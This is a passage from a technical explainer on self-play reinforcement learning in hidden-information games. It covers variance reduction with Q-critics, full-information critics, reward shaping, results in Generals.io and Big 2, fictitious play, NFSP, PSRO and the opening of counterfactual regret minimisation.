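δ⁺ₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ).

The advantage estimate is Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) plus the weighted sum of these new errors. In the hidden version of matching pennies, the critic assigns +1 to a reply of heads and −1 to a reply of tails. Subtracting the value of either reply from the resulting reward leaves zero. The estimate for the first player's choice is therefore zero in every game, as it should be.

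Q-boosting treats chance as a player with fixed probabilities, so an agent can also subtract the luck of a card draw, provided its critic has learned what each possible card is worth. Fan and Farina prove that, at λ = 1, Q-boosting leaves the policy gradient correct on average even if the critic is inaccurate. Whenever later moves would add noise to GAE, Q-boosting with a sufficiently accurate Q-critic also has a smaller mean-squared error than GAE with a perfect standard critic. In matching pennies, the Q-critic is accurate enough if every Q-value is off by less than ¼.

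Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO) adds this estimator to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The tests used phantom tic-tac-toe, liar's dice and a version of the board game Hex with hidden stones, which are all small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Under a shared training schedule, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15 per cent lower than that of four other policy-gradient methods, but training took 4 to 7 per cent longer.

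The size of this gain depends on tuning. In a separate comparison, the researchers varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy random. With each method at its best setting, VRPO led its closest rival by about 9 per cent in Hex, 14 per cent in phantom tic-tac-toe and 3 per cent in liar's dice. VRPO's performance also dropped more than its rivals' when the penalty was too weak.

For a larger test, Fan and Farina used dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which a "landlord" plays against two "peasants" and the first player to empty their hand wins for their side. The final VRPO agent beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by an average of 0.152 points a game over 100,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.004. It also beat the program from *DouZero* (2021) by 0.286 points. VRPO overtook PerfectDou with about 40 per cent of the training steps PerfectDou had used, and it received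 rewards only at the end of each game. But the programs also differ in their networks and in how they represent moves, so the match does not isolate the effect of the estimator.

In two-player no-limit hold'em, VRPO won an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand against the program Slumbot over a million hands. The uncertainty was ±19 thousandths, and Fan and Farina do not call this a decisive win. By comparison, a program that always folds would lose 750 thousandths per hand. VRPO used no search during play.

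### Critics that see every card

During training, VRPO's critic receives all the players' cards, while its policy receives only what the player could see. The earlier Uno example shows why this helps. Ann's red 4 was worth 0.1 against the red 7, 0.5 against the yellow 7, and 0.42 on average when Ben chose at random among his playable cards. A critic with only Ann's information can at best estimate 0.42, which is 0.32 too high against the red 7 and 0.08 too low against the yellow 7. These errors, which depend on Ben's hand, enter the estimate of Ann's advantage.

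Letting the critic see the hidden cards is fair because the finished agent plays without it. The hidden cards also don't distort what the policy learns. Suppose Ann could play her Wild instead, and that it is worth 0.3 against either hand. In one game out of five, Ben has the red 7 and the critic rates the red 4 as 0.2 worse than the Wild. In the other four, it rates the red 4 as 0.2 better. On average the red 4 is 0.12 better, which matches the difference between its value from Ann's point of view, 0.42, and the Wild's 0.3. Her policy receives the same input in all five games, so it learns from the average. Self-play weights that average correctly because each of Ben's possible hands turns up as often as his policy produces it.

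Subtracting the critic's value for a situation does not change the average lesson either. If o is what Ann can see, her move probabilities add up to 1, and so

Σ π(a | o) ∇log π(a | o) = ∇Σ π(a | o) = ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ stands for the change as training adjusts the policy's weights. Multiplying every term by the same number V(s) still gives zero, even if V(s) depends on cards that Ann cannot see.

The critic's input also needs to include what the policy remembers. Two games can have identical hands, draw piles and discards, even though Ann saw Ben fail to answer a green card in only one of them. She may play differently because of that memory, which would give the two situations different values. A critic whose input is only the current cards has to give them the same value. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) shows that this common design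 can bias learning and proposes an unbiased alternative. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) describes the solution as a value function of both the history and the hidden state. It also justifies the faster learning mathematically, though only for agents with linear critics.

Extra information does not guarantee efficient learning. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, the basic algorithm can need an impractically large number of games in a class of single-agent problems. The critic also does not need to see everything. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy gradient stays unbiased with any extra signal that depends on the hidden state. In its experiments,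 carefully chosen partial signals sometimes worked better than the full state.

In *PerfectDou*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested a full-information critic in dou dizhu. The critic received everything the policy received, including recent moves, plus the other players' hands and the minimum number of turns each opponent would need to play out their cards. The researchers compared four versions of their agent with DouZero after about a billion training steps each. The "step rewards" in the table are extra rewards during the game.

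| Version of the agent | Games won against DouZero | Average points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information critic and step rewards | 73.2% | +1.270 |
| Step rewards only | 71.7% | +1.180 |
| Full-information critic only | 73.8% | +0.490 |
| Neither | 50.9% | −0.307 |

Step rewards and showing the critic the hidden hands each greatly improved the basic agent. Once the agent had step rewards, however, showing the critic the hidden hands added only 0.09 points a game.

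Fan and Farina's tests suggest that the benefit also depends on λ. They included two versions of PPO, one with a critic that has a single player's view and one with a full-information critic. Lower exploitability is better:

| Game and setting | PPO, one player's view | PPO, full information | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, λ = 0 | 0.180 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| Hex, λ = 0.95 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.079 |
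| Phantom tic-tac-toe, λ = 0 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.090 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, λ = 0.95 | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.090 |
| Liar's dice, λ = 0 | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| Liar's dice, λ = 0.95 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.092 |

At λ = 0.95, letting PPO's critic see everything makes little difference and seems to hurt slightly in liar's dice. At λ = 0, where the estimate depends most on the critic, it helps in all three games. VRPO still does better than PPO at λ = 0, although its formula reduces to the ordinary one-step TD error. Its better results there must come from something else, such as how it trains its critic, which also learns from stored games.

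### Players that see every card

Giving the hidden cards to the policy itself is riskier, since the policy has to manage without them later. The mahjong program Suphx began its reinforcement learning with an "oracle" that could see the opponents' tiles and the wall from which players draw. Li and colleagues then randomly hid more and more of this information during training until none was left. Teaching an ordinary agent to copy the finished oracle did not work well, because the oracle based its moves on tiles the ordinary agent could not see. In preliminary experiments, the researchers had more success when they trained both agents together and limited how much the two could differ.

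Once the researchers had removed the hidden tiles from Suphx's input, they had to train it further at a much lower learning rate and discard some unstable examples. In offline tests, the agent trained with the oracle stage was stronger than one trained the same way without it. On the Japanese mahjong site Tenhou, Suphx reached a long-term rank of 8.74, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players.

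*ScrofaZero* (2021) describes another approach, for the Chinese trick-taking game Gongzhu. During training, all four hands are open and tree search supplies a target for each move, as in AlphaZero. Open hands remove the randomness of hidden cards and make training more stable, but they also leave players no reason to bluff. According to the paper, the method may neglect such strategies.

### Rewards before the end of the game

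Reward shaping gives the agent extra rewards during the game. Carelessly chosen rewards can change what the agent tries to do. If an Uno agent earned 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.1 for every card it played, it would score 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 for winning with its first seven cards, but −1 + 3 = 2 for losing after playing 30, so it would do better to prolong the game and lose than to win quickly.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function φ that scores each situation, and the agent receives the change in that score:

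r_shaped = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

For two-player Uno, φ could be Ben's card count minus Ann's, divided by 10. When Ann holds three cards and Ben five, φ is 0.2. If Ann plays a card, φ rises to 0.3 and she gets a bonus of 0.1. If Ben then plays one, φ falls back to 0.2 and Ann loses the bonus.

With γ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel over a whole game, leaving φ(end) − φ(start). If φ is always zero at the end, the total is −φ(start), whatever the players do. Shaping then adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it changes how soon the agent gets feedback without changing any player's best responses or the equilibria.

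PerfectDou's step rewards also come from changes in a score, which is how many more turns the landlord needs to finish than the peasant closer to finishing. Calculating the score requires everyone's cards, which is acceptable because only training uses it. But the score as defined does not return to zero at the end of the game. If the landlord wins while the nearest peasant still needs four turns, the landlord's total reward is higher than if that peasant needed one. These rewards can therefore change which policy is best. In the ablation, removing them left the share of games won almost unchanged but lowered the average result by 0.78 points a game.

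Suphx also needed earlier rewards, because a mahjong game on Tenhou has 8 to 12 rounds and the reward depends on the final ranking. A badly played round in a winning game would therefore receive the same credit as a good one. The score of a single round is also misleading, since a leader may sensibly let a weaker rival win the last round. Li and colleagues trained a network on human games to predict the final reward after each round, and used the change in its prediction as the reward for that round. The resulting agent was stronger, and it learned to discard safe tiles when it had a large lead instead of trying to win another round. Li's Uno agent gets its intermediate rewards from tree search, which the section on Uno experiments covers.

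### Winning at Generals.io with only a final reward

Generals.io is an online strategy game with hidden information, long matches and almost no luck. Two players command armies on a grid, moving at the same time, and try to capture each other's base, called a general. They see only the cells near their own territory, plus the total army and land of each side. Chance determines only the map and the starting positions.

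In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent first on human games and then by self-play, with potential-based reward shaping that rewarded it for having more land, soldiers and castles than its opponent. Without shaping, the self-play agent became too aggressive, and strong defenders could exploit it. The agent trained with shaping won 71.9 per cent of its games against the one trained without it. After further training against several earlier versions of itself, the agent reached the top 25 on the public leaderboard.

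A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) dropped the human games, the shaping and the earlier opponents. The new agent used PPO and always played against its current self. Its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, even though its self-play games averaged about 730 turns.

The agent did need help at the start. Two random players on a full-sized map almost never capture a general, so the agent had hardly any signal to learn from. The researchers first placed the generals 2 to 6 steps apart, then increased the distance in four stages, to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and 17–28 steps. Training moved to the next stage once the agent won at least 60 per cent of 512 games against a random opponent. Uno's rewards are delayed but not hard to find, because random players still empty their hands by accident and almost every game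 produces a winner.

After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the public leaderboard for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, counting a few games played after the two months. It also won all 13 games against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program, and 22 of 23 against the 2025 agent, losing the other because of a connection failure.

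The new agent learned, from win/loss rewards alone, to infer hidden facts. After the two sides had met but before the enemy general was visible, one part of the network focused on the correct 3×3 block of the map on 32 per cent of turns. Random guessing would be right 1.6 per cent of the time.

Two techniques that needed little computation also helped. Each training step used only the quarter of the moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative, because many others came from games that were already decided. This halved the time per iteration, and in a one-day comparison the filtered runs finished 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of the unfiltered runs. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 150-point lead means winning about 70 per cent of games.) To play games after training, the researchers used a running average of the network's weights, which was about 65 Elo points stronger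 than the latest weights after the early phase of training.

Straka and colleagues also compared sparse and shaped rewards, with four training runs of each on smaller maps. The shaped runs led by an average of 150 Elo points after 24 hours and 90 after 48. At 48 hours, two of the four pairs were level, and the shaped run led by 152 and 219 points in the other two. The researchers suspect that the gap would narrow further with more training, since their final agent saw roughly ten times as many game turns, but they did not run the shaped version for that long. Shaping clearly saved time, but the final agent reached superhuman play without it.

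### Four learning methods in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compares several methods on a small budget, whereas the Generals.io result came from one method with a large budget. Big 2 is a four-player card game in which each player starts with 13 cards and tries to be the first to play them all. The winner gains a point for each card left in the other players' hands, and each loser loses a point for each card left in their own.

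Patwa trained one agent with PPO and three with methods that estimate the value of each move. Monte Carlo learning uses the full return of the game as its target. SARSA's target is the next reward plus the estimated value of the move the agent actually makes next, while Q-learning uses the value of the highest-valued next move instead. All four agents had the same information and similar networks, and each trained on 320,000 games, which took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. Each then played 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent. An agent as good as its opponents would win 25 per cent of its games.

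| Method | Against random players | Against simple greedy players | Against stronger rule-based players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| Monte Carlo | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| SARSA | 81.0% | 44.2% | 30.6% |
| Q-learning | 79.2% | 49.8% | 27.3% |

PPO did best against every opponent. Patwa suggests that PPO can improve its policy before its value estimates settle, whereas the other methods need good estimates for many rare situations. The experiment does not test this explanation. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

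A moderate bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, further raised PPO's win rate against the rule-based players from 37.1 to 43.5 per cent. The rate fell to 39.7 per cent when Patwa doubled the bonus. With the moderate bonus, PPO won 43.5 per cent of games after training against its current self, 40.6 per cent after training against earlier versions of itself and 37.8 per cent after training only against the rule-based players. In principle, training against those players should eventually produce a best response to them, but Patwa suspects that it exposed the agent to too narrow a range of situations.

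The same method does not always work best in other card games. *DouZero* reports that earlier attempts at dou dizhu with deep Q-learning, and with the policy-gradient method A3C, made unsatisfactory progress. The DouZero program used Monte Carlo learning and beat all earlier programs, but it received far more training than Patwa's agents. When Yang and colleagues trained PPO without a full-information critic or step rewards, it lost points to DouZero after the same number of training steps.

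## Fictitious play

The simplest way to improve by self-play is to repeatedly learn the best response to the current policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and never settles. Each policy in the cycle loses every game to the next one, so exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value.

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that repeated best responses reach an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, but generally fail to when information is hidden. Backward induction explains the difference. In Go, a best response worked out for every position gets all the final moves right in the first round, the next round corrects the moves before them, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, no move is right against every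 opponent policy, so the first round cannot produce a correct final move for later rounds to build on.

### Brown's procedure

George Brown described a remedy in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and published it in 1951. In fictitious play, each player answers the average of everything the opponent has played so far, instead of the opponent's latest policy. If bₜ is a player's choice in round t, that player's average after the round is

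āₜ = āₜ₋₁ + (bₜ − āₜ₋₁) / t.

Each new choice moves the average by a fraction 1/t of the distance between them, so later rounds change it less and less.

The table shows two players using this procedure in rock-paper-scissors. When several moves are equally good, both prefer rock to paper and paper to scissors. This rule determines their moves in rounds 1, 4 and 10. Since the game is symmetrical, the players always make the same choice, so one set of columns describes both.

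| Round | Choice | Average: rock | Average: paper | Average: scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Paper | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Scissors | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Scissors | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
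| 8 | Scissors | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Scissors | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 10 | Rock | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The choices still cycle, and an opponent who knew the next one could beat it every time. Only the average improves, and not in every round. For example, choosing paper a third time in round 4 makes scissors a stronger reply. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact pattern under this tie rule. The players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, then rock seven times, with each run two rounds longer than the last. The history grows faster than the runs, so each run shifts the average less. After 900 rounds, the players have chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and the average has an exploitability of about 0.022.

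### When the average converges

After any round, the value of the game lies between the expected payoff that the first player's average policy guarantees and the most that player can expect against the second player's average policy. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the gap between these two payoffs shrinks to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, so the average policies approach equilibrium.

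Robinson's proof works up from smaller games to larger ones. If some move is never a best response during a long stretch of rounds, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it. The theorem already holds for that game, so the gap between the players' accumulated scores grows only slowly. If every move is a best response at some point in the stretch, all the accumulated scores must be fairly close together, which limits the gap directly. In both cases, the gap becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds.

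The proof also covers a version in which the players take turns updating. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that this was the version Brown published, although nearly all later work has the players update simultaneously. Robinson found that play seemed to converge faster in numerical examples when the players took turns.

Fictitious play can approach equilibrium without settling on one policy. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) considers a game in which the first player picks one of two options and the opponent guesses which. The first player earns 1 if the guess is right, 0 if it is wrong, and ¼ if the opponent refuses to guess. Refusing is the opponent's only equilibrium policy, while the first player's equilibrium policies include choosing the first option with any probability from ¼ to ¾. Moon proves that in games of this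 kind, if the average policy starts outside the set of equilibrium policies, it keeps moving among them forever. This does not worsen exploitability, but it means that a changing policy does not prove that training is unfinished.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the average may not approach equilibrium. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave the classic counterexample, with two players and three moves each. In a simple game of this type, each player picks a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores a point by matching the second player's number, and the second player scores a point by picking the number after the first player's, with 1 following 3. Otherwise they score nothing. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick each number with equal probability.

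Under fictitious play, the second player moves one number ahead, the first player eventually follows, and this repeats around the circle. Each run in this game is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, whereas in rock-paper-scissors each run is only two rounds longer. The latest run therefore always makes up about a third of the history, and the average keeps oscillating.

This example also rules out a general guarantee for games with three or more players, even zero-sum ones. Adding a third player who never moves and who loses a point for every point the other two score makes the game zero-sum. The first two players have the same incentives as before, so they continue to cycle. Fictitious play does converge in some other classes of games, such as those in which all players receive the same payoff, but Robinson's theorem does not cover Uno with three players.

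### How fast the average converges

In the rock-paper-scissors example, exploitability falls roughly as 0.67/√t, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate, 1/√t, in every two-player zero-sum game. Robinson's proof implies only a much slower rate, which is slower still when the players have more moves to choose from.

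Two counterexamples have since disproved the conjecture. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) uses a game in which the first player scores 1 for matching the opponent's choice and 0 otherwise. The result depends on breaking every tie in the least helpful way. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves that with a fixed tie-breaking rule, fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in the same game.

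Wang closed this loophole with a game that has ten moves per player and no ties after the first round. It contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. While the players cycle within one copy, the links cancel the progress they made in the others, so when they return to a copy, it is as if they were starting over. The table compares the rates for games of this size.

| Result | Exploitability falls as | Extra rounds needed to reduce it tenfold |
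|---|---|---|
| Karlin's conjecture | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Wang's game | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| Daskalakis and Pan's game, with the least helpful ties | t^(−1/10) | 10¹⁰ times as many |
| Guarantee from Robinson's proof | t^(−1/18) | 10¹⁸ times as many |

Many games may still behave as Karlin expected. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that other researchers have verified the rate for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. It also describes newer variants, including anticipatory fictitious play, in which each player also considers the opponent's next move.

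### Averaging policies in a game tree

Brown's procedure assumes that each player makes a single choice. A longer game fits if that choice is a complete plan, with a move for every information set. But a player with 20 information sets and two moves at each has more than a million such plans. Storing move probabilities at each information set is more practical, though averaging them then requires care.

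Suppose Ann can either stop for a payoff of 0 or continue and then choose left or right. Against her current opponent, right earns 1 and left loses 1. Her old policy continues in one game out of ten and then goes left. Her new policy always continues and then goes right. To mix the two equally, Ann would toss a coin before each game to pick a policy and follow it until the end.

Over 2,000 games, she would reach the second choice about 100 times under the old policy and 1,000 times under the new one. She would therefore go right on 1,000 of 1,100 visits, or 91 per cent. Averaging the two policies' probabilities at that point gives only 50 per cent, because it weights both policies equally even though the old one rarely reaches that choice.

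| | Old policy | New policy | Plain average | Correct mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probability of right after continuing | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Average payoff | −0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The correct mixture earns 0.45, exactly halfway between the two policies' payoffs, but the plain average earns nothing. For policies πₖ with shares wₖ, the correct probability of move a at information set s is

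π(a | s) = Σ wₖ xₖ(s) πₖ(a | s) / Σ wₖ xₖ(s).

Here xₖ(s) is the player's own reach probability, the product of the probabilities that policy k gives to the player's moves on the way to s. The opponent's moves and the shuffle multiply every policy's chance of reaching s by the same factor, which cancels.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that fictitious play with these weights keeps its convergence guarantee, while the work per round grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. They compared it with plain averaging in Leduc hold'em, the six-card poker game, over five runs of 400,000 rounds. The weighted version reliably came much closer to equilibrium than plain averaging, which remained noisy.

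Even the weighted version has to visit every state of the game in each iteration, so the researchers tried learning from sampled games, a method they called fictitious self-play. In five minutes of training, the weighted version did better in ordinary Leduc hold'em, but fictitious self-play learned faster with a 60-card deck. In a version of the last betting round of Texas hold'em, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the weighted version was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. (These figures add the two players' possible gains without halving the sum.) That game has about 10 million states but only about 4,000 information sets, so an agent that learns from its own point of view has far less to cover.

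### Neural fictitious self-play

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) extends the sampling method to games too large to represent in a table. Heinrich and Silver gave each agent two neural networks, one for the best response and one for the average policy, and each network learns from its own memory.

| | Best-response network | Average-policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The estimated value of each move | The probability of each move |
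| Training method | Q-learning | Imitation of the agent's own past best responses |
| Memory | Recent moves from all games | A random sample of moves from every best-response game so far |
| Memory size for Leduc hold'em | 200,000 moves | 2 million moves |
| Share of training games it plays | 10% | 90% |

Before each game, the agent picks one of the two networks at random and plays the whole game with it. It picks the best-response network with probability η, the mixing parameter, which Heinrich and Silver set to 0.1. If both agents always used their average policies, they would produce no best-response games for the average-policy network to imitate. If they always used their best responses, each would learn to beat the other's latest policy, and the cycling would return. With η = 0.1, each agent learns a best response to a mixture of 90 per cent average policy and 10 per cent latest best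 response.

Storing moves from whole games also applies the reach weights automatically. In Ann's example, the memory would hold ten moves to the right for every move to the left, because the new policy reaches the second choice ten times as often. A network that imitates those records learns to move right 91 per cent of the time, without calculating any reach probabilities.

The average-policy network's memory has to represent the entire past. Once it is full, new moves replace old ones at random, so that every best-response move so far is equally likely to be in it. In Leduc hold'em, training diverged when the researchers kept only the most recent moves, and progress stalled when they raised η to 0.5.

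The full method reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc hold'em, about what the exact method achieves after 1,000 rounds. For comparison, Heinrich and Silver trained agents with DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. The resulting policy was highly exploitable, as expected of a deterministic policy in poker. They also trained a second network to record DQN's average behaviour, but this average did not approach equilibrium either. They attribute the failure to DQN's training games, which all came from its latest policy and covered a narrow range of situations. Averaging afterwards is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to train against the average.

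NFSP started without expert knowledge of poker and played limit Texas hold'em against the three best programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It lost to them by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand, each with an uncertainty of about 9 thousandths. A player who always folds would lose far more, and Heinrich and Silver considered the agent competitive with superhuman programs.

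However, the agent in these matches always played its average policy's most probable move. In tests against one of the three programs during training, this version lost about 20 thousandths per hand, while the average policy lost about 50. Fictitious play's guarantee applies only to the average policy, so the match results are weak evidence of how much a worst-case opponent could win.

### Double oracle and PSRO

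Fictitious play gives every past response the same weight, including the poor ones from early rounds. The double oracle algorithm recalculates the weights each round. It keeps a list of policies for each player and calculates an equilibrium of the smaller game in which players may use only the policies on their lists. It then searches the full game for each player's best response to the other player's equilibrium mixture, adds that response to the player's list, and repeats. When neither player's best response does better than their current mixture, the two mixtures form an equilibrium of the full game.

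In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both lists contain only rock. The best response is paper, so both players add it. With rock and paper on the lists, the equilibrium is always to play paper, and the best response is scissors, so both players add that too. With all three on the lists, the equilibrium is an equal mixture, and the algorithm stops. It finds the exact equilibrium after two additions to each list, while fictitious play only approximates it after 900 rounds. But the algorithm had to list every move in the game, which would be impossible in Uno.

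Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Each list contains trained neural networks. The program plays them against one another to fill in a table of average results and uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents. It then trains a new network against that mixture by ordinary reinforcement learning. Several older methods differ only in the mixture they choose:

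| Opponents during training | Method |
|---|---|
| The latest policy only | Repeated best response |
| All earlier policies, equally often | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium mixture of earlier policies | Double oracle |

The researchers also tried mixtures that give every earlier policy some weight. A network trained only against an equilibrium mixture may never encounter the situations that the mixture avoids, and may play badly if an opponent creates them.

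In laser tag, a game with a limited field of view, agents earned less when paired with agents from a separate training run than with those they had learned alongside. The average reward fell by 34 per cent on one small map and 72 per cent on a larger one. For agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO, it fell by 5.5 and 15 per cent.

In Leduc hold'em, PSRO and its parallel version improved faster than NFSP at first, but NFSP later reached a lower exploitability. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues suggest that NFSP can learn accurate probabilities for each decision deep in the game, whereas PSRO only mixes complete policies at the start. PSRO did better against fixed, weaker opponents, perhaps because its networks had trained to exploit a range of flawed policies.

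The equilibrium of a short list of policies can be a poor guide to which policy to add next. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that this weakness affects every rule that chooses the mixture using only results between policies already on the list. For any such rule, there is a game with N moves in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add all N moves. In some of these games, the equilibrium uses only three moves, and a better-informed rule would find it after at most five additions, even if N were 100.

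That better rule requires the payoffs for the full game, which are unavailable in practice. Zhang and colleagues approximate it by training several candidate policies in each round. For each candidate, they estimate how exploitable the best mixture would be if that policy were added to the list, then add the one with the lowest estimate. With the same number of training games, their method reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO.

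### The cost of each round

Fictitious play and double oracle treat finding a best response as a single step, but in a large game that step is a complete reinforcement learning problem. If play converged as fast as in the rock-paper-scissors example, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 would take about 4,400 rounds. Patwa's shortest training time for a Big 2 agent on a laptop was seven hours. If every round took that long, the process would last about three and a half years.

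A network can start each round from its previous weights because the opponent's average changes less and less. After round 99, the next response changes it by only a hundredth. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver show that a perfect response to the old average could then fall short against the new one by at most 0.02 points in a game with payoffs of +1 and −1. NFSP goes further by training both networks continuously, without finishing any response. But the convergence proof allows imperfect responses only if their errors shrink to zero over time, and nobody can guarantee that for a neural network in a game the size of Uno.

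Because the latest response is always exploitable, the agent also has to maintain the average, using either a second network, as in NFSP, or a collection of old ones, as in PSRO. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) cite both requirements as drawbacks in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. In their benchmark, covered in the section on policy-gradient self-play, neither NFSP nor PSRO outperformed simpler methods.

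## Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) doesn't require players to find a best response, the step in fictitious play that takes the most computation. Both players start with a simple policy, such as choosing every move equally often. After each round, they shift probability towards the moves that would have done better. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) calls it the dominant family of algorithms for solving large games with hidden information.

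### Regret matching

A player's regret for a move is how much more they would have scored by always choosing it. Suppose Ann has played ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Ben, who chose rock five times, paper twice and scissors three times. She would have scored 1 by always playing rock, 2 with paper and −3 with scissors. If she actually scored −1, her regrets are 2 for rock, 3 for paper and −2 for scissors.

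Regret matching turns these numbers into a policy. It ignores moves with negative regret and chooses the others in proportion to their regrets, so Ann would next play rock with probability 2/5 and paper with probability 3/5. In symbols,

p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b),

where R⁺ equals the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise. If no regret is positive, the player usually chooses all moves equally often. Fictitious play would always choose paper here, because paper is the best reply to Ben's record. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, stress that their rule gives some probability to every move that would have been better, and not only to the best one.

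The rule keeps regrets small whatever the opponent does. If Ben plays rock next, Ann's mixture scores 0.6 on average, while rock would score 0 and paper 1. Her new regrets are −0.6 for rock and +0.4 for paper. Multiplying each by her old regret for the same move and adding the results gives 2 × (−0.6) + 3 × 0.4 = 0, and the sum would also be zero if Ben played paper or scissors. This means the new regrets are at right angles to the old positive ones, so by Pythagoras' theorem the sum of the squared positive regrets grows by at most a fixed amount per round. After T rounds, the total regret is at most of order √T, so the average regret per round is at most of order 1/√T.

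In a two-player zero-sum game, small regrets imply that the average policies are close to equilibrium. Let u be Ann's average score, and suppose that neither player's average regret exceeds ε. No fixed policy would have earned Ann more than u + ε against Ben's past policies or, equivalently, against their average. The same limit on Ben's regret means that Ann's average policy guarantees her at least u − ε. The two averages therefore form an equilibrium to within 2ε, as Zinkevich and colleagues state. This reasoning does not cover the players' latest policies, which may keep cycling as they do in fictitious play.

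Regret matching guarantees the rate of order 1/√T that Karlin conjectured for fictitious play. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that no rule can guarantee a faster rate when players draw their moves at random, because luck alone can produce average regrets of that order.

With three or more players, small regrets do not imply a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that a variant of their rule leads instead to correlated equilibria, in which a referee could privately tell each player what to do and no player would gain by disobeying. The CFR-based program Pluribus still reached superhuman strength at six-player poker, though without the two-player guarantee.

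### Counterfactual value

Regret matching needs one regret for each option, and a long game has far too many complete plans for that. CFR therefore applies the rule separately at each information set, where there are only a few moves. This requires a measure of how good a move is at that point. The counterfactual value of move a at information set I is

c(I, a) = Σ r(h) v(h, a).

The sum runs over every situation h in the set. As before, r(h) is the probability that chance and the other players' choices bring play to h. The term v(h, a) is the expected return if the player makes move a at h and everyone then follows their current policy. The earlier formula for the value of an information set divided a similar sum by Σ r(h). CFR omits this division, so a decision counts for less when the deck and the other players rarely lead to it.

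The player's own earlier moves do not affect r(h). If they did, a player whose current policy avoided an information set would learn nothing about what to do there. The word "counterfactual" refers to the assumption that the player tried to reach the set.

In each round, a move's regret changes by its counterfactual value minus the average for the current policy:

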